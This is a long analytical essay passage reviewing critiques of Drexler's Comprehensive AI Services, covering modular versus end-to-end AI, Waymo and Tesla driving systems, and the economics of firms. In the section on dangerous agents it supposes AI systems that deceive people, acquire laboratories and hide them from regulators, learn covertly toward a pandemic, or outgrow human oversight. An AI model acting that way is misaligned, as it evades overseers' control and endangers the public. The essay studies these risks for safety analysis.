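Two years after his summary, Shah still agreed with his objection but put it differently. He said that for each task there is some level of data, model size and computing power above which an integrated system does better, at least in situations like those it trained on. Below that level, a structured system usually does better. The level is higher for harder tasks. As all three resources grow, integrated systems become the better option for more tasks, while structured systems become able to do harder tasks that were previously out of reach.

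Some invented numbers show how this works. Let *x* be the logarithm of computing power to base 10, so that adding 1 to *x* means ten times as much computing, and score each system on an arbitrary scale. On an easier task, suppose the two kinds of system score:

modular = 40 + 5*x*  
integrated = 10 + 15*x*

The modular system starts 30 points ahead, but the integrated system gains 10 points on it with each step, so they are level at *x* = 3. On a harder task, suppose the scores are:

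modular = 20 + 5*x*  
integrated = −40 + 15*x*

The modular system now starts 60 points ahead, and the lines cross at *x* = 6. The integrated system needs a thousand times as much computing power to catch up on the harder task as on the easier one.

| *x* | Easier task, modular | Easier task, integrated | Harder task, modular | Harder task, integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 30 | −10 |
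| 4 | 60 | 70 | 40 | 20 |
| 7 | 75 | 115 | 55 | 65 |

At *x* = 4, someone who looked at the most advanced use of AI would find a modular system doing the harder task and might conclude that Drexler was right. Someone who looked at the easier task would see that an integrated system had recently replaced a modular one and might conclude the opposite. Both observations fit Shah's account, so examples from a single moment are poor evidence for either side. Following one task over time is more informative.

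The result also depends on the integrated system's line being steeper. If its score on some task were 10 + 5*x*, it would stay 30 points behind the modular services however much computing power people added. Drexler's argument about sparse links is, in effect, that something like this holds for very broad collections of tasks, because training them together brings little extra benefit. Shah's evidence for the steeper line came from individual tasks and is strongest there.

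Shah expected the pattern to continue until AI reached roughly human level and "a little past that", and made no prediction beyond that point. In the discussion of his post, Ngo raised the possibility that services might spread through every industry without ever becoming good enough to be comprehensive, while separate research on agents overtook them. In that case, no collection of services would ever perform the hardest tasks, and Drexler's model would describe the early stages of AI much better than the later ones.

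### Self-driving cars as a test

In his January 2019 review, McCluskey noted that modularity makes ordinary software easier to develop but seems to matter less in machine learning, where systems often relearn from scratch things that another component could have supplied. He suggested self-driving cars as a test of how far machine learning was pushing developers away from modules. If Drexler was generally correct, McCluskey expected the main driving software to contain more than ten independently trained modules. If Drexler was wrong about modularity, he expected fewer than ten. He looked briefly for the actual number but found no clear answer.

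The number has since fallen at the leading companies. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, originally used many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for noticing when a light turned green. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this arrangement "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale, and recommends fewer, larger models.

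Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a current design with three main parts. One combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and reacts quickly. Another, trained using Google's general-purpose model Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Both feed into a third, which predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path. The parts communicate through learned vectors, and during training errors pass back through all of them. This design closely resembles the commenter's example of services that share a language model and train together.

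Tesla went further by moving city driving to a fully end-to-end network during 2024 and replacing the remaining hand-written rules at the end of that September (Fortune, 2025). A single network takes in video from eight cameras, along with sound, speed and navigation instructions, and outputs steering and acceleration. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained the choice in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a talk that reached a wide audience online in February 2026. He argued that modules lose information at every boundary. When some chickens were waiting by a road, the car had to judge from small movements of their legs whether they meant to cross, and he did not think anyone should have to build a "chicken leg detector" for that. In a June keynote with the same title, he said that a modular system is easier to debug but that its "overall ceiling is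 quite low".

By McCluskey's measure, Drexler was wrong about modularity in cars. The count isn't exact, because neither company publishes a full list of its learned components. Waymo slides from 2026 mention "multi-stage training", so its parts may do some of their learning separately. But both companies have moved steadily towards fewer and larger models, as Shah's account would predict for a task where data and computing power have become plentiful.

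Waymo's experience also gives Drexler some support. Its cars carry a separate AI-based system that checks every path the main model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can stop the car from following a bad one. This is close to Drexler's idea of having one service propose a plan and another look for faults in it. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said the company had tried end-to-end networks alone and found them not safe enough for a service of its size. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, since high safety standards favour the company with the longest record, and Axios judged that the debate was still open.

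Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, published in December 2025, explained why Waymo had kept its three parts. Waymo's research model EMMA went directly from camera images to driving plans, but it reasoned poorly about space and needed too much computing power. Separate parts also let engineers check that the sensor system has found every object in a scene. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov said that end-to-end is a way of training, not a type of design, so "you can still have modules". Understanding AI suspected that Tesla and a British rival, Wayve, were playing down their systems' modularity to impress investors. Wayve's diagram of its supposedly unified model, for instance, includes a "safety expert sub-system".

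Waymo and Tesla have tried to recover some of the transparency that Shah expected integration to remove. Waymo's model produces readable lists of objects and road features alongside its vectors. Tesla's can produce a three-dimensional reconstruction or verbal description of its surroundings, and Elluswamy compared these outputs to a record of the system's reasoning. Such outputs help engineers find mistakes but give less assurance than the boundaries Drexler had in mind. A correct list shows that the network detected those objects, but the part that plans the path also receives vectors that nobody can read and may rely on something not on the list. At Tesla, engineers can use the extra outputs in training and detach them when the car is driving.

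Cars are a narrower test than McCluskey's wording suggests, because driving is a single bounded task and Drexler had argued that end-to-end training was compatible with services of that kind. A car controlled by one network still provides a service and needs no goals beyond the journey. Drexler's stronger claim was that training one system on very different tasks would bring little benefit. Tesla is adapting its driving network for a humanoid robot, which is some evidence against that claim, although both jobs involve moving safely through physical space. A better test would use skills as different as driving and ancient Greek. Foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses, came much closer to providing such a test.

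## Would someone build a dangerous agent anyway?

Even if AI services could do everything an AGI agent could, somebody might still build the agent. Drexler expected this, and in section 32 of his report he explained why he thought the world could survive it. Wei Dai thought the explanation relied on a delay that Drexler had never justified. In a long comment thread under Shah's summary, he and Shah tried to work out what was supposed to cause the delay. A later reviewer of that post considered their exchange necessary for understanding the model.

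### Time to prepare

Drexler argued that superintelligent agents with goals of their own need not threaten the world's stability. In his view, superintelligent services can exist before AGI agents do, and people can use those services to strengthen their defences. They can make the defences very strong because nobody of comparable ability is opposing them yet. The defences can then contain any agent that appears later.

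The argument draws on a distinction between great abilities and what Bostrom calls superpowers. An agent has a superpower when it is ahead of the rest of civilisation combined in some ability, so at most one agent can have a particular superpower at any time. An agent that was brilliant at hacking would not have a hacking superpower in a world where equally brilliant services had already secured the computers.

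Drexler wanted to prepare for dangerous agents by having AI systems compete in simulations, with one team devising attacks and another defences. The organisers could tilt the simulated physics in the attackers' favour and give the defenders whatever extra resources they needed. People would then build the successful defences, with an ample margin, before any dangerous agent existed. They would also watch untrustworthy actors closely enough to put an upper limit on the physical threat each could pose. Drexler called this an abstract sketch and set aside the question of how powerful people might come to agree to it.

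Wei Dai asked why anyone would delay building an agent long enough for this to happen. He argued that once services were good enough, someone could combine several into an agent or use some to design one, so superintelligent agents would arrive at almost the same time as superintelligent services. He pointed out that Drexler had argued only that services *can* come first. Drexler writes that broad superintelligent services "will (or readily could)" precede such agents, which combines a forecast with an option that people might not choose.

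Wei Dai also thought that anyone who hoped to take over the world before the defences were ready would have a very compelling reason to build an AGI agent quickly. Dai thought Drexler had overlooked this motive in claiming that AGI agents offer no compelling value because services can supply the same abilities.

Shah replied with what he took to be Drexler's view, parts of which he did not share. An AGI agent would be little more capable than the services around it, so owning one would not let anyone take over. Someone might try to take over using services alone, and might succeed, but Shah thought Drexler was arguing only against accidents with AGI, not malicious use. Wei Dai answered that section 32 would then be unnecessary, because the police and armed forces could deal with an AGI agent the same way they dealt with people who used services.

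Shah suspected that Drexler added section 32 because so many people, including Shah, kept telling him that integrated systems would perform better. If so, the section is a fallback for readers who reject the earlier chapters. The missing delay would then be a more serious gap, because readers who think integrated agents perform better also have the most reason to expect people to build them early.

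### Where the delay might come from

Wei Dai's best guess was that Drexler expected AGI to need conceptual breakthroughs. In section 12, Drexler writes that the AGI model is "widely regarded" as requiring them, and two pages later he states the requirement as a fact, without arguing for it in either place. The same section says that services would lower the barriers to building AGI. Both claims can be true, but then the length of the delay depends on how quickly superintelligent research services could make the breakthroughs, and a collection of services that can develop any new ability should be good at making them.

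Shah suggested several sections that might contain a better argument, and Wei Dai went through them. He found that in most of them Drexler argues only that AGI agents would not come earlier than comprehensive services, not that they would come much later. Section 13 comes closest to the stronger claim. Drexler reasons there that an agent needs all the machinery that comprehensive services need, and that its builders must also integrate it into a single, autonomous, self-modifying system.

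Suppose the services take an amount of work *C* to build, and joining them into an agent takes a further amount *J*. Building the agent takes *C* + *J*, so it cannot take less work than building the services alone. But once the services exist, only *J* remains. People would have a long time to prepare only if *J* is large even for builders with superintelligent help. Drexler does not show that it is, and Wei Dai saw no reason why joining the services would be difficult.

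In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, a July 2023 review of his own report, Drexler wrote that large language models had "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut the argument from complexity, because they showed how a single system could have broad abilities. He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that they would likely be built. He skipped sections 26 to 37 in the review, so he did not discuss how this would affect the period of preparation.

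The 2019 report considers one case with no delay, in which developers are about to build opaque, self-improving systems that nobody can trust, and have no comprehensive services to help them. Drexler proposed using the untrusted systems only to compete at producing the most compact program that can still learn a wide range of tasks. A program that can learn Go, translation and vision from data supplied later doesn't need to contain any geography or history, so pressure for compactness would remove almost all knowledge of the world, and with it any basis for a harmful plan. The developers could then build services from the compact program. This method might help a careful developer who had come close to disaster, but it wouldn't stop someone who wanted the agent.

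### A plan to cure cancer

Shah gave his own reason to expect a delay. The training methods of the time produced systems that optimised over a limited period, such as one game, and it was unclear how to get very long-term planning out of them. The one exception he could imagine was that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, might produce a long-term planner if the training environment was so complicated that nothing else did well in it. But he did not see how merely connecting bounded services would produce a system that optimised over the long term.

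Shah gave an example with two services. A plan maker thinks for an hour and produces a plan for some long-term task. A plan executor carries out the next step of a plan already under way. Both count as services because they finish their jobs in bounded time. Together they are generally intelligent, but he claimed that they would have no instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding interference.

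Wei Dai asked what would happen if someone told the plan maker to cure cancer. The one-hour limit applies only to its thinking, so the plan itself could take longer. The plan might end cancer by causing human extinction, and it might include deceiving people who would try to stop it. If step 40 were to acquire a thousand laboratories and step 41 were to hide them from regulators, the executor would carry out step 41 like any other. Neither service would have a goal beyond its current job, but together they would still gather resources and evade control.

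Shah agreed that he had "said the wrong thing". He now thought the instrumental goals were "one level up", in the plan and not in the service that produced it. This still seemed to him a different kind of problem from an agent with dangerous goals of its own, and easier to address, but he admitted he couldn't really explain why.

Later in the exchange, Shah said part of the reason is that people can inspect a plan and reject a step before the executor reaches it. A separate service could also predict whether people would approve of the plan if they understood it. Shah thought an AGI agent would be too opaque for people to find a plan inside it, and would not let them change its goal. He also thought the prediction service would be safer than an agent doing the same job. An agent trying to predict human approval as accurately as possible might manipulate people into approving of more predictable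 things, whereas the service would not search for ways to influence them.

Drexler's example of a planning service is a system for engineering design, whose work people could inspect at several points. One part discusses the request with the client, another turns it into a technical specification, and others propose designs and test them in simulation. The proposals are then screened and compared before anybody builds them. Drexler counted this oversight as part of the job, but warned that it is not enough, since people may approve of things that harm them.

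Inspecting plans helps only if developers actually do it. Wei Dai had imagined someone in a hurry who removes whatever makes the plans readable to people and optimises them for a machine instead. Shah replied that if checking plans were easy enough, it might become standard practice, and that developers would gain very little by skipping it. That is reasonable to expect of most developers, but section 32 is meant to protect the world from those who would skip the check anyway.

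*Tools want to become agents*, a LessWrong post, suggests another way a plan maker could become more dangerous. A good plan makes the best use of the requester's resources, which include the plan maker itself. The most efficient plan for curing cancer may therefore be to let the AI that made the plan run the laboratories. The AI could recommend this without any drive towards power, just because it would be the most capable manager available.

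Wei Dai and Shah never agreed on which systems they were arguing about. Shah said that Drexler would not call a plan maker and executor with internet access an AGI agent. He understood Drexler to use the term for an integrated system whose training directs all its intelligence towards one long-term goal. Wei Dai was concerned with anything that could do similar damage. Shah accepted that the timing of agents was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough that everyone should believe them. He still thought Drexler had given some support for them, in terms that LessWrong readers seldom used.

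The length of the delay depends on which kind of agent is meant. An AGI agent in the strict sense might take much longer to develop than services, but a system that makes plans and carries them out could arrive as soon as good long-term planners did, and Drexler expected planning to be one of the services. Wei Dai found it plausible that strategic planning would be among the last services to arrive, as Shah had suggested. In that case, however, the defenders would also have to do most of their preparation without it.

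*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the delay Drexler hoped for would make the eventual agents more dangerous. Language models that plan well but do not act are useful and mostly harmless for now, but agents would be able to use that planning ability as soon as they arrived. Since people will make agents anyway, the post considers speeding up research on agents and slowing down work on planners, so that the first agents have less planning ability to use. Drexler saw the interval between services and agents as time to build defences, so which view is right depends on whether people actually use it that way.

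### Learning without trying

Inspecting plans also requires being able to find them. Shah returned to this issue two years after his summary, when he felt more strongly that Drexler had not dealt with systems that learn or plan while in use. Drexler had separated learning from competence, and a system that still has to learn how to do something harmful may seem likely to give people some warning, because they would see its clumsy first attempts and correct it.

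Shah thought this was a mistake. A system would learn to take over the world by making a plan, identifying what it did not know, and learning that, rather than by trying and failing. If the plan involved engineering a pandemic, for example, it might read genetics textbooks until it was confident of success. From outside, this would look like a system studying biology, which a medical research service would have good reason to do. Switching off the training method after development would not help either, because a system can pick up information by reading and keep it in an external memory.

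Shah connected this to mesa-optimisation, the idea that training may produce a system that searches for ways to reach some goal, possibly not the one its developers intended. If that happened inside a service, the service could have its own long-term plan. The goals would then be back at the level where Shah had said they were hardest to address. His argument establishes that people should not count on an early failure to reveal such a system, but not that training will produce one.

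### Why people would choose agents

Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that agents would be more useful as well as more dangerous. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which Branwen has since extended, is mainly a reply to Karnofsky's proposal for AI that gives people information and leaves them to act on it. The argument is partly economic and partly about intelligence.

The economic part of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step limits how much anyone can gain by speeding up the others. Suppose a machine takes ten hours to analyse a problem and a person takes one hour to review the answer. Removing the person would save only an eleventh of the time. If the machine becomes a thousand times faster, its share falls to 36 seconds, and the review takes up nearly all of the remaining time. Removing the person would then make the whole process about a hundred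 times faster. The gain from removing the person therefore grows as the AI improves.

People may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they picked from moves the computer proposed. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now mostly prepare openings. Branwen added that users generally want the result, not the advice. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route would rather already be at the destination.

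Branwen's argument about intelligence is more unusual. Branwen treats a system's choices about its own computing as actions, including which part of an image to examine, which examples to learn from and how long to think. Such choices make learning more efficient. For example, a medical trial whose results are analyzed as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Branwen also observes that an agent can always behave like a tool by not acting, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

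This argument weakens the case for Karnofsky's tools more than the case for Drexler's services, which are allowed to act in the world. A system can also make most of the choices on Branwen's list while doing a bounded job. A translator that decides which words to concentrate on still stops at the end of the text. When a commenter brought up the essay, Shah replied that services could get the benefits of self-improvement from one another. One service could choose better training data for the translator and another could redesign its network, so the translator would keep improving without working on itself.

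That reply covers improvements made between jobs better than choices made during one. A service that had to consult another at every step would be slow, and developers would be tempted to merge the two. Shah agreed with Branwen on this point, because he already expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services. In another comment, he said he would predict that somebody would build an AGI agent if researchers found one learning algorithm that was good at everything, because an agent could then offer large economic benefits that services had not yet captured.

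In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo described how a company might end up with an agent without setting out to build one. He imagined a chief executive who gets strategic advice from one AI and has another carry it out. Once the executive can no longer improve on either, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It could merge its narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and might give that system an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

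Ngo's example is awkward for Drexler's claim that people at the top would keep their authority. Drexler thought that even a leader short of time could choose among the AI's options by instinct, but he made an exception for leaders forced out by more powerful people who no longer trusted them. Shareholders have that power over a chief executive. If they saw a rival earn more without one, they could remove theirs, however much the executive wanted to stay. Drexler classed the building of unsafe agents as a "bad-actor risk" because he thought responsible developers would have safe methods with few drawbacks, but the company in Ngo's example is behaving much as companies normally do.

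Ngo thought a dangerous agent could also arise from the overseer, the service that would assign work to the others. The overseer might need training episodes of any length, so it would lack the time limit that keeps ordinary services short-sighted. If it developed its own goals, it would already control services that together could achieve almost anything. Making each service safe would offer little protection, because the harm would come from how the overseer combined them.

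He also expected researchers to prefer agents even if another approach worked equally well, because people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals. He thought unified agents would eventually overtake services, and he did not want to rely on global coordination to prevent people from building them. He concluded, with less confidence, that most technical research should still concentrate on agents. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, which is more than the four and a half removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths.

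AI companies later set out to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to business sense and user demand, much as Branwen had predicted. A commercial agent that completes an assigned task can still be a service in Drexler's sense, so these products do not settle whether anyone will build an AGI agent. They do show that competition favours systems that act on their own over those that wait for approval.

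### Mistakes that nobody intends

Wei Dai separately objected that Drexler presented the human side of the problem mainly as a question of what people might choose to do with their new abilities. Wei Dai wanted to ask how to design systems of people and AI together to minimize total risk. He acknowledged that many others in AI safety also discussed misuse and neglected how AI makes human error worse. But he worried that Drexler's framing would give developers an excuse. They might tell themselves that services were coming anyway, that they were building only one of them, and that its use was somebody else's concern.

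Shah was more hopeful, because people could build services to help with these problems too. Some might assess how disruptive a new technology would be or whether a plan closed off too many future options. Others could point out people's blind spots or remind them how uncertain their values are. Wei Dai asked how anyone would build such a service. History offers few examples to train it on, and a narrow system could easily miss what was new about a situation. A general-purpose reasoner might do better, but by the time one existed, AI would already have produced many risky technologies. People would also need a way to know whether to trust its answers.

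Shah admitted that he could not explain how to build one. He was extrapolating from AI's continuing progress on more complex tasks, and compared the process to iterated amplification, a proposed training method that breaks a hard question into easier ones until a simple system can answer them. He thought that people could, at any time, handle tasks one or two levels above what individual services could do. Wei Dai replied that the services needed for safety might be several levels up, and that people would have trouble restricting access to the more basic ones in the meantime. Shah agreed.

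Their agreement on this point raises the timing problem from section 32 again. Services that improve human judgement have to be ready before services that put greater demands on it, just as defences have to be ready before dangerous agents. Drexler gives no reason to expect the protective services first in either case, and a service for designing new drugs or weapons has clearer measures of success to train on than a service for making people wiser.

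### What defence would require

Even with enough time, Drexler's defenders would need extensive powers. One commenter doubted that an AI police force made up of services could match one made up of agents. Shah replied that watching surveillance footage for people who break rules is a bounded task that people were already automating. That may answer the technical doubt, but it offers little reassurance about life under such a system.

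Charlie Steiner took up this question in *Take 6*, posted on 7 December 2022 as part of a daily series of opinions about alignment. He argued that Drexler's future sounds like business as usual only because people have worked hard to keep it that way. At present almost anyone is allowed to build an AI. If a small group with the right system could destroy the world, somebody would have to end that freedom and filter the public's access to superintelligent services. The people already in power would control the services and use them to preserve the existing order. Steiner called the result a totalitarian police state, though preferable to extinction. He compared it to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which argued more openly that dangerous technologies might call for something similar.

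A commenter asked why this was a problem for AI services in particular, since any way of stopping people from developing rogue AGI would seem to have the same implication. Steiner conceded that the problem was "not very specific", but said it had not been obvious to him. Another commenter thought the controls could be narrower. Governments would need a monopoly on most AI-controlled weapons, but people could keep unrestricted personal assistants as long as those had no access to dangerous resources.

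Drexler's text supports some of Steiner's reading. It calls for continuous surveillance and for measures to block threats before they develop. But the plan in section 32 is to make the world physically secure regardless of what unfriendly agents want, so that people can coexist with them. The plan does not depend on a ban on building AI. Drexler hoped for unobtrusive security and "minimally-restrictive law". He accepted that crude measures might mean strong interventions or tight limits on what people could own, and presumed that well-designed ones could be milder. How mild they could be depends on the resources an attacker would need to cause a catastrophe, which he did not try to estimate.

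## Does economics favour many services or a few large systems?

Shah and Ngo had both predicted that competition would push developers towards large, unified systems. In his February 2019 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson pointed out that people had long made similar predictions about companies, and he defended Drexler's report using economists' research on why those predictions failed. Four months later, Wei Dai argued that AGI would remove the main costs that stop companies from growing, in which case the same economics would count against Drexler.

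### Lumpy innovation and lumpy tasks

Hanson had argued for years against "foom", the idea that one small AI project might improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. He thought it unlikely because most progress comes from many small improvements, so a single discovery seldom puts one team far ahead of the others.

He read Drexler as making a similar argument about tasks. Tasks are lumpy if one system has to do them all because dividing them up would be very inefficient. If tasks are not lumpy, separate firms can supply narrow services, and no service has a job so broad that taking over the world would help finish it.

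Whether AI improves in small steps or large jumps doesn't settle whether one general system will serve customers better than many narrow ones. Suppose twenty companies improve their AI in small steps and none gets far ahead, but customers always do best with one system that handles everything. The result would be twenty AGI agents. Or suppose one company discovers a training method that doubles the quality of every narrow service. Nobody would need an AGI agent, but that company may end up owning most of the services. Hanson's older argument makes a single dominant AI less likely, but it doesn't show that services will stay narrow, so Drexler needs a separate reason to expect that.

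Hanson noticed that the critics agreed with Drexler on one important point, that people can see and control the connections between services more easily than what happens inside them. He thought the real disagreement was about efficiency. McCluskey, Shah and Ngo suspected that a single system would do some large bundles of work much better or more cheaply than separate services, and a system with such a broad role might be dangerous if it had the wrong values.

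### The monopolies that never came

Hanson compared this fear to an old one about capitalism. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to dominate each industry, and the monopolists to merge into a few giant firms that would run everything. Many people still find this plausible. They worry less about an economy of small firms, because competition limits what each firm can do and its actions are easier to see. According to Hanson, however, most scholars today do not think firms would become huge, even without regulation.

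Their reasons come largely from research on whether a firm should make something itself or buy it. A carmaker, for example, can make its own seats or order them from a supplier. Making them is better if the seats must change whenever the car's design does, or if a contract covering everything the carmaker cares about would be hard to write. Otherwise a specialist can usually make them more efficiently. Hanson expected the same considerations to limit the size of AI services.

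The comparison is imperfect because the number of firms and the breadth of AI systems are different things. One firm can own a hundred separate services, and many firms can rent the same general-purpose model. Hanson's evidence is about ownership, while Drexler's safety argument depends on the boundaries between tasks. Ownership and task boundaries are still somewhat connected, because a firm that buys a service has to specify what it wants and what it will pay, which encourages bounded jobs.

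### A market inside the computer

Hanson said Drexler's model "seems built on" a proposal that Drexler and Mark Miller published in 1988. *Markets and Computation* described software that would organise itself as a market, which they called "agoric" after the Greek word for a marketplace. Each program would pay for the processor time and storage it used, and charge other programs for its services. A program in fast memory would pay a higher rent, but could charge more because it responded sooner. No program could read or alter another's internal data, a protection Drexler and Miller compared to property rights.

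The 1988 paper also anticipates the argument that a collection of services need not be an agent. Miller and Drexler considered human society the most intelligent system then known, because people with different skills can together achieve things that only a superhuman genius could achieve alone. They wrote that a society or a computer market can serve its members' goals, although the system as a whole "will typically have no goals". Some continuity is likely because Drexler helped write both works, but Hanson inferred the connection and did not trace particular ideas from one to the other.

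Miller and Drexler expected programs to group themselves into the software equivalent of firms, so the smallest possible pieces would not always win. They drew on the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets coordinate production so well. Coase answered that using a market has costs. Buyers and sellers have to find each other, negotiate, keep accounts and establish trust, and a firm avoids much of this by directing its own staff. Very small programs would face the same problem, since the accounting could cost more than the work. Miller and Drexler therefore expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", with competition determining how large the islands became.

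They even proposed removing boundaries to save money. A compiler, which translates programs into a form a machine can run, could merge several components into one "complex, non-modular piece of code" and divide the savings among them. The 1988 position was therefore more flexible than a simple preference for modules. However, people would still have written each component separately and could go back to the originals, which they can't do with a network trained end to end.

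### What ten handovers cost

An invented example shows what specialised services have to achieve to be worth the trouble. Suppose a job passes through eleven services, so there are ten handovers, and each handover loses 2% of the job's value. One service might misread a request, for instance, or leave out something the next one needed. The share of the value that remains is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

If a single system could do the job with no such losses, the services would break even only if specialisation raised the value of the work by about 22% (1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.22). The losses compound, so a job with thirty handovers would need a gain of about 83%.

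Large organisations also waste effort. If the single system lost 10% of the value to internal coordination, the services in the first case would need a gain of only about 10%. The make-or-buy question depends on both kinds of loss and on the benefit of specialisation. Ngo's complaint that many tasks do not divide neatly is in effect a claim that there are many handovers or that each one loses a lot of value. Hanson replies that people have usually underestimated the losses inside a single large system.

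### The charge against the critics

Hanson thought it was "far too common in the AI risk world" to assume that the history of business and software had little bearing on AI. He wrote that people had greatly overestimated how easy it would be to create giant firms, and that inexperienced programmers similarly overestimate how easy it is to build large programs without much structure. He accepted that machine learning systems had less visible structure than the programs they replaced, but expected systems with a much wider scope to need much more structure. He added that particular kinds of system had become more integrated or less integrated many times in the past, and that these changes revealed little about any long-term trend.

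McCluskey considered whether people might underestimate AI services, as they do markets, because decentralised systems are hard to picture. He gave the idea little weight because Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not seem especially likely to underestimate markets. Hanson called it "crazy cultish" to judge a possible bias by how well two particular people seemed to resist it.

That criticism of McCluskey's reasoning is fair, but the broader charge is less fair, because Shah had also appealed to the past. He had noted that end-to-end training had overtaken structured methods in one field after another. He and Hanson disagreed about which part of the past was the better guide. Hanson's cases cover a far longer period and many more industries, while Shah's concern the technology people were using to build AI.

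Hanson suggested that governments could address fears of large AI companies by removing some of the factors other than efficiency that make technology firms large. For example, complying with regulations has fixed costs that small firms find harder to bear, and some taxes and rules apply to trade between firms but not to the same exchange within one firm. He also mentioned incentives to pool patents, and the lack of rules requiring new networks to serve all customers on equal terms.

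### Hanson's own forecast

Hanson explained his expectations more fully in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He argued that innovation is not very lumpy. His evidence was that academic citations are spread among papers in much the same way in every field, with the most-cited papers receiving only a fairly small share of the total. He also noted that the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose quite smoothly from about 1800. He accepted that the Go program AlphaGo was a lump, but thought computing had produced comparable ones for seventy years.

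He thought intelligence depended on having many tools, none of them fully general, because specific tools provide most of the value among other kinds of tools. He might change his mind if there were evidence that the architecture of human brains differed in important ways from that of other primates' brains, since this would suggest that a single design change could matter a great deal. He also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That estimate already looks much too long, but being wrong about the date does not by itself show that progress comes in large lumps.

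Drexler and Hanson both expected many AI systems, developed through ordinary research and a long series of improvements. Drexler counted on most of them having no long-term goals. Hanson thought competition and institutions could restrain systems that did have goals. He based this on research on the agency problem, the difficulty of getting somebody to act in another person's interests, which he said does not find that the problem gets worse when the agent is smarter. If services turned out to behave like agents, Drexler would lose one of his main safety arguments, but Hanson's forecast would be largely unaffected.

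### Copies that want the same thing

Wei Dai argued that research on firms is a poor guide to AGI because it is mostly research on people. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, began with the advantages that large companies already have. They can spread fixed costs over more output, and some products become more useful as more people join the same network. Mergers between monopolists in different industries also bring gains. As separate companies, each charges the others more than its product costs to make, which discourages some worthwhile trades, whereas divisions of one company can supply each other at cost.

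Companies stop growing because their coordination costs rise faster than their staff numbers. Dai attributed most of these costs to people wanting different things. Employees may avoid work or hide information that would make them look bad, and managers may try to enlarge their own departments. The company then has to pay for monitoring, which is imperfect. If all the workers were AGIs that reliably tried to do what the chief executive wanted, nearly all these costs would disappear. The AGIs could ask one another for information and trust the answers. Dai saw no reason why having copies of one AGI run the whole economy would not maximise output.

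As a commenter later pointed out, Bostrom had made part of this argument in *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that an AI with "perfectly loyal parts" could avoid many of the inefficiencies of human organisations and keep secrets better.

Shah found the argument compelling if people could build human-level AGI that did what they intended. He thought it would not apply to Drexler's services, because each would be optimised for its own task and they would probably conflict as employees do. Dai agreed, but saw this as a further problem for Drexler, because it gave developers another reason to replace services with AGI. He added that a self-modifying agent would improve faster than a collection of services with the same resources, since it would not lose effort to internal conflict.

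Shah replied that he expected services mainly because they seemed easier to build than AGI, a reason Dai's argument did not affect. That may explain why services would come first, but not why they would last. Drexler wanted people to accept the extra work of having AI systems check one another's plans, and Dai seems to have identified that work as a drawback. Copies that trust each other completely could skip the checking, but they would also make poor critics of one another.

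Shah had another doubt, based on his experience in large companies. Their plans had been too large and complicated for him to understand, even though he did not feel at odds with their aims, and he thought loyal AGIs might have the same trouble. Dai answered with an arrangement that Hanson had described, in which each division runs like a separate company and a chief executive steps in only where coordination would be worthwhile. Shah worried that a division with no outside competitors could become inefficient without anyone noticing, but accepted that separate accounts would help. By the end of the discussion, he was more convinced that conflicting interests were the larger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had said that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai had asked Hanson what the other obstacles to coordination were but received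 no answer.

A programmer who works alone has no conflict of interest with anybody, yet still divides a large program into modules. Miller and Drexler attributed this to the limits of what one mind can keep track of, since changes in one part of a program can have unexpected effects in another. Dai's argument therefore weakens Hanson's evidence about firms more than his evidence about software. An AGI that could keep track of much more than a person might need fewer modules, but shared goals alone would not remove the need for them.

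Dai also thought, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, that some countries might nationalise their productive resources and put one AGI in charge of everything, and that other countries would then have to do the same or fall behind. Shah doubted that efficiency alone would force countries to do this, because a less efficient country does not disappear the way a bankrupt company does, but he agreed that military competition could. He expected antitrust laws to keep restraining companies and worried more about governments that their citizens could no longer control. Dai recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected the Soviet Union's planned economy to outperform markets, and called this a "cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future" that applied to his own argument too.

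Hanson's conclusion holds only if the forces that limit firms and unstructured software remain strong when AI does the work. Dai's holds only if conflicting aims cause most coordination costs, copies of an AGI share one person's aims, and those copies can match specialised systems at each task. Dai thought copies could specialise without their values diverging, so his view still allowed for division of labour.

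### Markets of AI agents

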